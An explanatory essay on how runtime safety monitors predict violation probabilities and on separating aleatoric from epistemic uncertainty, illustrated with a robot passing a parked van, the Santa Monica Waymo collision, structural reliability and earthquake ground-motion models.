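# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Predicting Safety Violations

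## What a predicted violation probability says

A safety monitor is a program that follows a running system and estimates the probability that the system will soon break a safety rule. Engineers attach such monitors to aircraft, cars and robots, and more recently to software agents that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The estimate is a single number between 0 and 1 that combines two kinds of uncertainty without separating them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even when every true probability is known, as with the toss of a coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, which more data, better sensors or a better model could reduce.

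This kind of monitoring is a form of runtime verification, which checks a system while it runs instead of proving beforehand that every possible run is safe. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an execution step by step and gives one of three verdicts: the rule holds, the rule fails, or the steps so far leave the matter undecided. For most safety rules, the verdict is usually undecided. For example, a car that has not hit anyone so far could still hit someone later. A probability is useful here because it distinguishes undecided runs that are very likely to stay safe from those that are about to break the rule.

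### Rules, horizons and hidden states

A safety rule has to be exact enough that anyone with a full record of events could decide whether the system had broken it. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway that ground vehicles may cross, with a rule that requires a minimum distance between the plane and the ground traffic at all times. The prediction also needs a horizon, which is how far ahead it looks, in steps or seconds. Without a horizon, the probability has no definite meaning, because almost any machine will break some rule if it runs for long enough.

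The state is the set of facts about the system and its surroundings that determine the chances of what happens next. For the landing plane, it includes the true positions of the plane and the vehicles. An observation is what the sensors report, and it may leave out or distort parts of the state. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses a similar runway example, in which a perception module reports one vehicle's position with an error that shrinks as the plane approaches. The monitor receives only the sequence of reports. If two reports place the vehicle to the right of the runway and the next one places it in the middle, the risk of landing depends on how often the module makes that mistake at that distance and on how vehicles tend to move.

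This condition, in which the observations do not determine the state, is called partial observability, and it is the usual case. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) notes that agents in real environments, physical or virtual, rarely have complete information about the state. Waiting does not always help. Bollig describes a machine with an internal fault that observers cannot see directly. In one design, a visible signal appears two steps after the fault, so an observer who keeps watching can infer that the fault occurred. In another, the machine looks the same with and without the fault, so watching longer never reveals it.

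Formally, a monitor is any function that takes a sequence of observations and returns a number between 0 and 1. An operator sets a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted violation probability exceeds it. A low threshold produces many false alarms, while a high one misses dangerous situations. Some monitors, such as the one in *ProbGuard* (2025), instead compute the probability of staying safe and intervene when it falls below a limit. A limit of 0.95 on staying safe is equivalent to a threshold of 0.05 on violation. The ProbGuard monitor supervises software agents built on language models, and it might intervene by stopping the agent, asking a person to check, or calling a planner to steer the agent back to safety.

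### The parked van

In an invented example, a delivery robot is about to pass a parked van that blocks its camera's view of the ground behind it. A pedestrian is standing there with probability 0.2 and, if there, steps out in front of the robot with probability 0.3. The safety rule is that nobody may enter the robot's path while it passes, so stepping out counts as a violation even if the robot brakes in time. In this model, a violation cannot happen if there is no pedestrian.

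The horizon is the few seconds it takes to pass the van. The state is whether a pedestrian stands behind it. The observation is a camera picture of the van and a clear road ahead, which is the same in both states. The predicted violation probability is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The monitor raises an alarm and the robot slows down if the threshold is 0.05, but the robot drives on if the threshold is 0.10.

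Whether a 6% chance of a violation at one van is tolerable depends heavily on the horizon. If the robot passes fifty such vans in a day and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one violation that day is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%.

Real cases closely resemble this. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV stopped in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's own statement, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge from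 behind the SUV and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Before she began to emerge, the sensors had no direct sign of her, so the car was in the same position as the robot in front of the van.

### The risk function and the ideal monitor

Skurka and colleagues separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the risk function, which takes the true path, meaning the sequence of states so far, and returns the probability that the system will break the rule within the horizon. Engineers often use "risk" for probability multiplied by the size of the harm, but here it means the probability alone. In the van example, the risk function is 0.3 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if nobody is. The robot cannot evaluate this function because it has only the observations, not the path.

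The ideal monitor is the best available substitute. It is the function of the observations that comes closest to the risk function on average, given the true probabilities and a stated way of measuring error. Skurka and colleagues measure error by squaring the difference between the reported number and the true risk. Under that measure the ideal monitor reports the expected risk given the observations:

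ideal monitor(observations) = sum over all paths of Pr(path | observations) × risk(path)

The weights come from Bayes' rule. The probability of a path given the observations is its probability beforehand, times the probability that it would produce these observations, divided by the overall probability of the observations. In the van example, both states produce the same picture with certainty, so the weight on a pedestrian stays at 0.2 and the sum is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06. Junges and colleagues use the same weighted sum, but their model assigns no probabilities to some behaviour, such as how a ground vehicle moves. As a precaution, their monitor takes the highest value that the sum could have under any way of resolving that behaviour.

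Why is the expected risk the best report? A few lines of algebra show it for the van. If the monitor reports some number *a*, its average squared error is

0.2 × (0.3 − *a*)² + 0.8 × *a*² = 0.0144 + (*a* − 0.06)²

The second term is zero when *a* is 0.06 and positive otherwise. Reporting 0 because there is probably nobody there gives an error of 0.018, and reporting 0.3 as if the pedestrian were certainly there gives 0.072. Pishro-Nik (2014) proves the general result by the same steps in the textbook section *Mean Squared Error (MSE)*, writing the error as a quadratic in the reported number and setting the derivative to zero to show that the conditional expectation minimizes it. The result covers every estimate that uses only the observations, however complex.

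No report can remove the remaining 0.0144, which reflects the distance between 0.06 and the actual risk. The actual risk is 0.3 if somebody is there and 0 if nobody is, so the ideal monitor's prediction is wrong for every van that gives this picture. It is five times too low when somebody is there and too high otherwise. Skurka and colleagues remark that the ideal monitor "may still exhibit wrong risk assessments" and attribute this to the mismatch between the system and what the monitor can observe. The ideal monitor is the best predictor in the sense that no other use of the same picture does better over many vans.

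The ideal report also depends on how error is measured. If designers used the plain distance between report and risk instead of its square, the best report for the van would be 0, because the risk is 0 in four cases out of five. A monitor that reported 0 would never raise an alarm. Squared error avoids that result but still treats an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size as equally bad, which is debatable when one wastes a few seconds and the other may lead to an injury. Skurka and colleagues therefore aim for what they call cautious monitors, which never report less than the ideal monitor does. A monitor that always reports 1 would meet this definition, so they look for the cautious monitor closest to the ideal one.

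### Four ways in which 0.06 can fall short

The ideal monitor requires the true probabilities, which a robot doesn't have. Suppose its monitor still reports 0.06. There are four ways this number can fall short of what the operator wants to know.

Suppose an onlooker across the street can see a pedestrian behind the van and knows that the predicted probability of 0.3 is exactly right. The onlooker still cannot say whether the pedestrian will step out in the next few seconds.

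The state is hidden from the robot, so the robot has to average over two situations. The onlooker, who can see behind the van, would put the violation probability at 0.3 or at 0, depending on what is there. A camera on the far side of the van would show the robot which situation it is in, without changing the pedestrian's behaviour.

The figure 0.3 is also an estimate from data, perhaps from counts of how often people standing behind parked vehicles walked out in front of traffic, and different records might have given a different figure. If the true value is 0.15, the violation probability is 0.03, and the alarm at a threshold of 0.05 was unnecessary. If the true value is 0.6, the violation probability is 0.12, and a robot with a threshold of 0.10 should not have driven on. The figure 0.2 for the presence of a pedestrian is also an estimate from data and could be wrong in the same way.

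Finally, there may be something behind the van that the model doesn't include. The model allows only for a pedestrian or nobody, so a dog, a child on a scooter, or a loose trolley on a slope falls into the 0.8 probability to which it assigns no risk. The calculation gives 0.06 whether or not the model's list of possibilities is complete.

A predicted violation probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A 0.06 based on a hundred thousand recorded crossings and a 0.06 based on a guess look the same to the operator and trigger the same alarm.

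### What one crossing can show

The outcome of a single crossing cannot show whether 0.06 was right. Suppose an engineer thinks the right value is either 0.06 or 0.12 and finds them equally plausible. A crossing without a violation had probability 0.94 under the lower value and 0.88 under the higher, so it raises the engineer's confidence in 0.06 from 50% to about 52%. A violation would lower it to 33%, which is some evidence against 0.06 but far from refuting it. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0 or exactly 1.

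Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates this with a card game that the player wins 75% of the time. Over 10,000 deals the success rate will be close to 75%, but on a single deal it can only be 0 or 100%. Dawid criticises an earlier analysis that tried to put a margin of error, from 12% to 99%, around the chance of winning that one deal. Dawid also recalls Barack Obama's remark, after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, that it had been "a 55/45 situation", and asks whether the outcome justified that assessment in any sense. Bin Laden was there, but he could also have been there if the right figure had been 40% or 90%.

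The crash in Santa Monica likewise does not by itself show that the car had underestimated the danger, just as a safe passage would not have shown that 17 mph was slow enough. Waymo argues, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, but that comparison concerns braking after the child came into view. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, the US road safety regulator NHTSA says it will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the presence of other children. The car could have observed all of these before the child came into view, and they bear on how probable it was that a child stood out of sight.

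Dawid concludes that the probability of a single event is always relative to an information base, which fits with judging a prediction by the information available at the time. The robot's 0.06 and the onlooker's 0.3 can both be correct, each for its own information. Dawid would test the calibration of such forecasts over many cases, by checking whether events given a probability of 6% happen about 6% of the time.

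Even a long record of outcomes cannot show whether the underlying probabilities are 0 and 1 or something in between, as Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. Suppose a thousand vans look identical to the robot, and sixty violations follow. Each van may have carried a probability of 0.06. Two hundred of them may have hidden a pedestrian who stepped out with probability 0.3, while the rest hid nobody. Or chance may have played no part, and sixty pedestrians had already decided to cross. The record can discredit a forecast of 0.06 if the count is far from sixty, but it cannot distinguish between these three accounts, because the expected count is sixty in all of them.

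## Chance and ignorance: the two kinds of uncertainty

Strictly defined, aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities for the given inputs. The rest is epistemic, and more data, better inputs or a better model could reduce it. "Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer 50%, as they would for a coin toss. They could remove their uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary (it means "head"), but no book could remove their uncertainty about the toss.

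More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Further tosses of a coin improve the estimate of how often it lands heads, but the result of the next toss stays as variable as before. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that, in risk analysis generally, additional data can improve an estimated distribution without reducing the variability it describes.

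### Coins and a weather forecast

A coin known to be fair has a 0.5 probability of landing heads. Before the toss, all of the uncertainty about the result is aleatoric, at least in a model that leaves out the physics of the throw.

Now someone tosses the coin and covers it. The result already exists and one look would reveal it, so the uncertainty is epistemic. A guesser should still give heads a probability of 0.5, because the guesser has learned nothing new.

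The covered coin also shows a weakness in a common definition of epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, expects epistemic uncertainty to shrink as training data accumulate, and many authors treat that as its defining feature. But a thousand more tosses would not reveal how the covered coin landed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves more generally that some uncertainty is not due to chance and does not shrink with any amount of the kind of data the predictor meets in use, yet disappears after a single observation obtained in another way. The definition above therefore mentions better inputs and better models as well as more data.

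A bent coin whose bias nobody has measured involves both kinds of uncertainty. The bias can be learned, but even a person who knew it could not say how the next toss will land. If every bias from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible, the average probability of heads is 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use these two coins to show that averaging hides the difference in uncertainty between them. After one head, the probability of another is still 0.5 for the fair coin, but it rises to 2/3 for the bent coin because a head is evidence that the coin favours heads.

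Hüllermeier and Waegeman take another example from Kull and Flach, who compared two weather forecasts in 2014. One forecaster is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, yet can hardly say whether it will rain. Another puts the chance at 20%, which seems more informative about the weather, but has so little data that a few more records might change the estimate to 10% or 40%. A forecast's distance from 50% therefore does not indicate how well founded it is. In a footnote, Hüllermeier and Waegeman admit that it is unclear what a 50% chance of rain on one particular day means.

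### Chance and degree of belief

Part of the confusion is that the word "probability" covers two ideas. Chance depends on the coin and how people toss it, not on what anybody thinks. Credence is a person's degree of belief, which depends on what that person knows. Before the toss of a fair coin, somebody who is certain that the chance of heads is 50%, and knows nothing else that bears on the result, should have a credence of 50%. Once the coin has landed but is still covered, the chance of heads is 0% or 100%, while that person's credence is still 50%. A person who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by its plausibility, which gave the credence of 50% for the bent coin.

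Philosophers dispute whether coins really have chances. The economist Knight wrote in 1921 that identical dice thrown identically should land the same way. If so, the outcome of every throw is fixed beforehand. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* describes two views of such a world. Compatibilists think it can contain chances between 0 and 1, while incompatibilists think the chance of heads is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it does not.

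The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti avoided the dispute by treating all probability as degree of belief. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends this position and argues that degrees of belief can describe randomness as well as ignorance. De Finetti's representation theorem connects degrees of belief to chance. If a person's beliefs about an endless series of coin tosses do not depend on the order of heads and tails, they are mathematically identical to the beliefs of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and spreads credence over its possible values.

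With this theorem, the designer of a safety monitor does not have to decide whether pedestrians' behavior is random or has fixed causes. The designer only has to treat the recorded pedestrians as interchangeable. "The true rate" then means the frequency that the record would approach as it grew longer. The assumption can fail, for instance if the early records come from a quiet street and the later ones from outside a school.

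### Knight's risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight separated uncertainty that people can measure, which he called "risk", from uncertainty that they cannot, which he called simply "uncertainty". Readers often mistake this distinction for the one between chance and ignorance. Measurement depends on grouping similar cases. Champagne makers know roughly what proportion of their bottles will burst, so they treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn but can predict the losses over many houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group, because too few other decisions are similar enough.

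Risk in this sense is not the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the bent coin's bias comes from ignorance, but anyone can measure the bias by tossing the coin repeatedly, so it counts as risk under Knight's definition. He also recognised that some ignorance remains after measurement: "at best statistics give but a probability as to what the true probability is."

Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty is closer to doubt about the model itself. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) proposes a third category, "ontological" uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate, and lists Knight's term among its older names. One example is the loose trolley behind the parked van, which the robot's model leaves out. Under the definition used here, uncertainty about the trolley is epistemic, because a better model would include it.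 This kind of epistemic uncertainty is especially hard to quantify, because nobody can assign a probability to a possibility they haven't thought of.

### Two robots with the same estimate

In the van example, the robot's model assigns a probability of 0.3 that a pedestrian standing behind the van will step out. Suppose two robots both use this figure but base it on different records. The first has met 8 pedestrians behind parked vehicles, of whom 2 stepped out. The second has met 998, of whom 299 stepped out.

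Each robot starts with a uniform prior, which treats every step-out rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then multiplies the plausibility of each rate θ by the probability of the records if that rate were correct. For the first robot that probability is proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁶, and scaling the curve so that its area is 1 gives

252 × θ²(1 − θ)⁶

Statisticians call this curve the Beta(3,7) distribution. In general, *k* step-outs among *n* pedestrians give Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1). Its mean is *m* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and its variance is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 3). The mean differs slightly from the raw frequency, which is 0.25 for the first robot, because the uniform prior has the same effect as observing one more pedestrian who stepped out and one more who did not.

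| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Step-outs / pedestrians | 2 / 8 | 299 / 998 |
| Distribution of the rate | Beta(3,7) | Beta(300,700) |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.138 | 0.0145 |
| Middle 95% of the distribution | 0.075 to 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Mean after one more step-out | 0.364 | 0.3007 |
| Mean after one more who stays put | 0.273 | 0.2997 |

Each of these is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the correct probability. Its mean is the number the robot uses for the next pedestrian. Its spread represents epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks toward zero as comparable records accumulate, while aleatoric uncertainty remains.

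If the probability that somebody is standing behind the van is exactly 0.2, both robots report a violation probability of 0.06. The range that very probably contains the true value is 0.054 to 0.066 for the second robot and 0.015 to 0.12 for the first. The first robot's true value has a 9% probability of exceeding 0.10, the higher of the two alarm thresholds considered earlier. The reported 0.06 is only the mean of each distribution, so it doesn't show how wide the distribution is.

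The terms "statistical" and "systematic" also cause confusion. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give them as synonyms of aleatoric and epistemic, respectively. Physicists, however, use "statistical" for error that comes from a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. In that usage, the first robot's standard deviation of 0.138 is both statistical and epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against equating the two pairs of terms and finds that "statistical aleatoric" uncertainty has no coherent meaning.

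### The weight of evidence

John Maynard Keynes described the difference between the two robots in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). For Keynes, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its "weight" depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability but always adds to the weight, since "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". In his example of an urn containing black and white balls, the probability of drawing white is 1/2 if the proportions are known to be equal, and also if they are unknown and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The weight is greater when the proportions are known.

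Keynes warned against equating the weight of evidence with a narrow margin of error. More evidence usually narrows the margin, but a surprising observation can widen it. Suppose a robot has met 8 pedestrians, none of whom stepped out. Its estimate of the probability that a pedestrian will step out has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.090. If the ninth pedestrian steps out, the mean rises to 0.182 and the standard deviation to 0.111.

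Keynes also rejected the idea that more evidence makes it more probable that a probability "really is" a certain value. For him, a probability is a relation between a conclusion and some evidence, and that relation is just as accurate when there is little evidence. His objection counts against reading the Beta distributions above as a robot's doubt about its own degree of belief. It does not apply if they are read as credence about a frequency in the world, because a belief about a frequency can be mistaken.

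Keynes was unsure whether weight had much practical significance, and there is still no agreed formula for it, as Peden (2018) notes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*. Peden defends a proposal by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, whose system allows a probability to be an interval and measures weight by how imprecise that interval is. Peden applies it to Karl Popper's paradox of ideal evidence. Before any tosses, an unfamiliar coin gets a probability of 0.5 for heads. After a million tosses, about half of them heads, the probability is still 0.5, so the tosses seem irrelevant if judged by that number alone.

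### Is the averaged probability enough?

Many Bayesians would answer that a decision requires only the single number. Suppose that a step-out would cause a loss *C*, and that each robot must pass the van now. If the rate is θ, the expected loss with a pedestrian present is θ*C*. Averaging over the second-order distribution gives 0.3*C* for both robots, so the spread of the distribution doesn't affect the result. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent forced to decide. Knight reached a similar conclusion about two men and an urn of red and black balls. One man knows there are three red balls to each black one, and the other knows only that both colours are present. If the second man has to bet, he must act as if the chances were equal.

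For one forced decision with a fixed cost the argument is correct. Its limits appear as soon as a second pedestrian matters. The probability that two pedestrians in a row step out is the average of θ², which equals the squared mean plus the variance. Dividing by the mean gives the estimate for the second pedestrian once the first has stepped out:

new estimate = mean + variance / mean

The estimate rises by 0.0191/0.3, or 0.064, for the first robot and by 0.00021/0.3, or 0.0007, for the second. The formula holds for any second-order distribution, as long as the pedestrians share one rate and act independently given that rate. An operator who sees only 0.3 does not know the variance, and so cannot tell whether one more step-out should change the estimate noticeably or hardly at all.

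The same gap affects forecasts over several crossings. The probability that none of the next ten pedestrians steps out is 8.7% under the first robot's distribution and 2.9% under the second's. The first figure is higher because low rates are still plausible under that distribution, and at low rates it would not be unusual for none of the ten to step out.

A Bayesian can fairly reply that all these figures come from ordinary probability calculations on the full distribution and require no separate theory of ignorance. That defends the Bayesian method, but not a monitor that reports only the mean. Knight insisted that people in practice make two separate judgments, "the formation of an estimate and the estimation of its value", and that their actions depend on both.

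### What engineers mean by a failure probability

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the distinction from risk and reliability analysis, where engineers estimate how likely a bridge or a building is to fail. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gave the often-cited definitions: an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace how the distinction then spread through machine learning. Senge and colleagues applied it to medical decisions in 2014. Varshney and Alemzadeh used it in 2016 to discuss a fatal self-driving car crash, which they attributed to extremely rare circumstances. Kendall and Gal brought it into deep learning in 2017.

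Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* that engineers still debate what a failure probability is, after more than 50 years of use. Some interpret it as an observable average of failures among similar structures, others as a degree of belief or as a nominal figure that depends on a model and the available observations.

*Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities*, an annex to the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's model code for probabilistic design, interprets probabilities as degrees of belief. It rejects the frequency interpretation for design because the data are almost always too scarce and too generic. It also finds a purely formal interpretation hard to maintain, since numbers without real-world meaning are of little use for updating on new data. The annex claims only that careful probabilities will be correct when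 averaged over a large number of decisions. These probabilities also exclude gross errors, which the annex names as one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from observed failure rates.

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) recommends that engineers report the failure probability as a distribution or an interval whenever knowledge is incomplete. Its simplest example is a structure that fails when the load exceeds its strength. Strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, both normally distributed. If these four figures are exactly right, the failure probability is 0.0027. Li and colleagues then treat each figure as uncertain by about a fifth of its value. The average failure probability rises to 0.022, and 95% of the distribution lies between roughly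 0.00000002 and 0.16.

The average rises eightfold because the errors do not cancel. A structure weaker than assumed can have a much higher failure probability, but a stronger one can lower it by at most 0.0027. This effect did not arise with the two robots, because the violation probability at one van is proportional to the step-out rate. When the relationship is curved, ignorance can change the predicted probability as well as the spread around it.

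Li and colleagues next add five measurements each of strength and load. The strengths average 43.6 and the loads 31, both less favorable than the earlier estimates, and the 95% range for the failure probability moves up to between 0.0037 and 0.24. They describe the ranges as narrower and report that the standard deviation, divided by the mean, fell by 63%. The ratio between the ends of the range did shrink greatly, but the distance between them grew from 0.16 to 0.23. Keynes's warning applies here too, because the engineers know more about the structure than before, yet the failure probability could lie anywhere in a wider band.

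## Hidden states: chance or ignorance?

In Li and colleagues' structural example, engineers could measure strength and load again, so part of the uncertainty was clearly epistemic. Uncertainty about a hidden state is harder to classify. What is behind the parked van is already determined, like the result of the covered coin toss, so the robot's uncertainty looks like ignorance. But a robot with one fixed camera cannot look behind the van, and it will be just as uncertain at every van that produces the same image.

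We can name each uncertainty after what is unknown. Outcome uncertainty means not knowing what will happen from a known state, such as whether a pedestrian known to be there will step out. State uncertainty means not knowing the current state. Model uncertainty means not knowing the correct probabilities. Suppose for now that the robot's figures of 0.2 and 0.3 are exactly right, so only outcome and state uncertainty remain.

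### Updating a belief

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states, given the observations. At the van, the robot's belief is 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.8 for nobody. Now give the robot a motion sensor as well. The sensor reports movement with probability 0.8 if a pedestrian is there and with probability 0.1 if not, perhaps because of a plastic bag in the wind. When a report of movement arrives, the robot updates its belief as follows:

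1. Multiply the belief in each state by the probability of the report in that state. This gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a pedestrian and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for nobody.
2. Add the results to get the overall probability of a report, 0.24.
3. Divide each result by that total. The belief in a pedestrian is now 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.667.
4. Multiply by the risk in each state and add. The violation probability is 0.667 × 0.3 + 0.333 × 0 = 0.2.

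Silence from the sensor is also evidence, and the same steps apply to it.

| | Movement reported | No movement reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian there, and this reading | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Nobody there, and this reading | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Overall probability of this reading | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Belief in a pedestrian | 0.667 | 0.053 |
| Violation probability | 0.2 | 0.016 |

After either reading, the alarm thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 lead to the same action, which they did not at 0.06. The two new predictions still average 0.06 when weighted by how often each reading occurs (0.24 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 0.016). Either reading will change the robot's prediction, but the direction can't be known beforehand.

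Each report of movement multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so a second report would raise the belief to 0.941 and the violation probability to 0.282. Further reports would bring the violation probability closer to 0.3 but never above it, because even if a pedestrian is certainly there, they may not step out. This assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If a plastic bag caused the first false report, it will probably cause the second too, and the robot will become too confident that a pedestrian is there.

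The state can also change between readings. Suppose a pedestrian behind the van leaves with probability 0.1, and one arrives at an empty spot with probability 0.05. The belief of 0.667 then becomes 0.667 × 0.9 + 0.333 × 0.05 = 0.617 before the next reading. If that reading shows no movement, the belief falls to 0.263 and the violation probability to 0.079. Filtering repeats these two steps, moving the belief forward in time and then correcting it with the new observation.

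### How much of the uncertainty comes from the hidden state

Count a violation as 1 and a safe passage as 0. The variance of the outcome under the original prediction is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, and it splits into two parts:

- **Outcome uncertainty** is the average variance once the state is known. With a pedestrian there it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and with nobody there it is 0. The average is 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042.
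- **State uncertainty** is the variance of the risk from one state to the other: 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.06)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.06)² = 0.0144.

The second figure, the error that remained for the ideal monitor, makes up about a quarter of the total. The motion sensor reduces it to 0.0082 on average and leaves the 0.042 unchanged. A report of movement, however, raises the state uncertainty from 0.0144 to 0.02, even though the robot has learned something. The report moves the robot's belief from 0.2 to 0.667, which is closer to an even split.

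Whether the 0.0144 is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what counts as an input, because aleatoric uncertainty is defined with the inputs taken as given. If the input is the camera picture, the true probability is 0.06 and all of the 0.0564 is aleatoric. If the input is the state, only 0.042 is aleatoric and the remaining 0.0144 is epistemic.

### The modeller's part in the label

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen built this dependence into their definitions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

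1. Engineers calculate risks with a model, and the uncertainties they sort are the ones that appear in that model.
2. They have a practical reason for sorting them, which is to find out which uncertainties they could reduce.
3. Whether they can reduce an uncertainty depends on their means as well as on the world.
4. So the label depends on whether the modeller sees a possibility of reducing the uncertainty.

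The 0.0144 is aleatory for a monitor with fixed sensors and no time to wait, because the monitor cannot reduce it. With the same pedestrian, van and probabilities, it is epistemic for a robot that can stop and look behind the van.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give more weight to another point, that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent on each other and that engineers who mislabel it may miss this. Suppose two robots pass the same van in turn, and a pedestrian who is there stays and decides afresh each time. The probability of two violations is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018. An operator who treated the two 0.06 risks as independent would calculate 0.06² = 0.0036, a fifth of the correct value. If the first robot commits a violation, somebody is certainly there, so the second robot's risk is 0.3. The formula for the second pedestrian in the earlier example gives the same result, 0.06 +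 0.0144 / 0.06 = 0.3. At fifty different vans with unrelated pedestrians, the operator would be right to treat the risks as independent.

### Earthquakes under two labels

Earthquake engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Their ground-motion models predict how strongly the ground will shake at a site from the earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the type of soil. Because any one region has few recordings, traditional models pool data from similar regions around the world and assume that the result holds everywhere. Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* that every site has its own layers of soil and rock, which amplify each earthquake in a repeatable way. A pooled model has no term for this effect, so it counts the repeatable difference as random scatter, much as the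 robot's camera treats all similar vans alike.

Newer models add terms for the site, the source of the earthquake and the path of the waves. Part of the scatter then no longer counts as aleatory, and the uncertainty about the new terms counts as epistemic. According to *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021), site terms alone cut the aleatory variance by about 30%. Two models in *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (2021), which use the full set of location effects, have an aleatory standard deviation 30 to 35% smaller than the pooled models they started from, which cuts the variance by more than half. Near recording stations, engineers can estimate the new terms from past earthquakes, so they know more than before. In remote areas they cannot, and there the aleatory variability falls while the epistemic uncertainty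 rises.

Uncertainty can also shift from epistemic to aleatory. Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, point out that simpler models have more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty. A modeller can therefore make ignorance seem to disappear by leaving things out of the model. The average hazard stays the same however the modeller divides the uncertainty.

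### Three objections

If the label "epistemic" or "aleatoric" changes with the model, it may seem useless. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that the distinction blurs on close inspection. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of official guidance on earthquake hazard studies, gives a practical example. For a site in the eastern United States, a model that places earthquakes at random and a model with many poorly known faults give about the same average hazard, but the second has far more epistemic uncertainty. Any decision rule that uses the epistemic spread therefore depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

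The van example confirms this complaint. One model might consist of a single line: "6% of vans that look like this lead to a violation." If that rate is exactly right, the model contains no epistemic uncertainty. A second model includes the hidden state and gives a 20% probability that the risk is 0.3 and an 80% probability that it is 0. Suppose the operator wants the robot to slow down whenever there is at least a 10% probability that the risk exceeds 0.10. The robot slows down under the second model but not the first, although both predict a risk of 0.06 on the same street. Liou and Abrahamson add that the true hazard will generally lie outside the epistemic range of a heavily simplified model. In the one-line model that range is the single value 0.06, while the actual risk at any van is 0 or 0.3. The objection therefore holds against rules that use the epistemic spread without specifying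 which model produced it.

Another objection, associated with de Finetti, is that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge, so there are not two kinds to separate. The National Academies panel supports this with the example of a covered coin: a rational person's bets should be the same just before the toss as just after it, while the coin is still covered. That is true if nobody will uncover the coin before the betting closes. Otherwise it makes sense to wait after the toss, when looking at the coin would reveal the result, but not before it. The panel relies on a similar distinction, taken from a 1995 study by Veneziano. Decisions should use the average hazard alone if it will stay constant over the life of a project, but should take possible changes into account if new information may change it.

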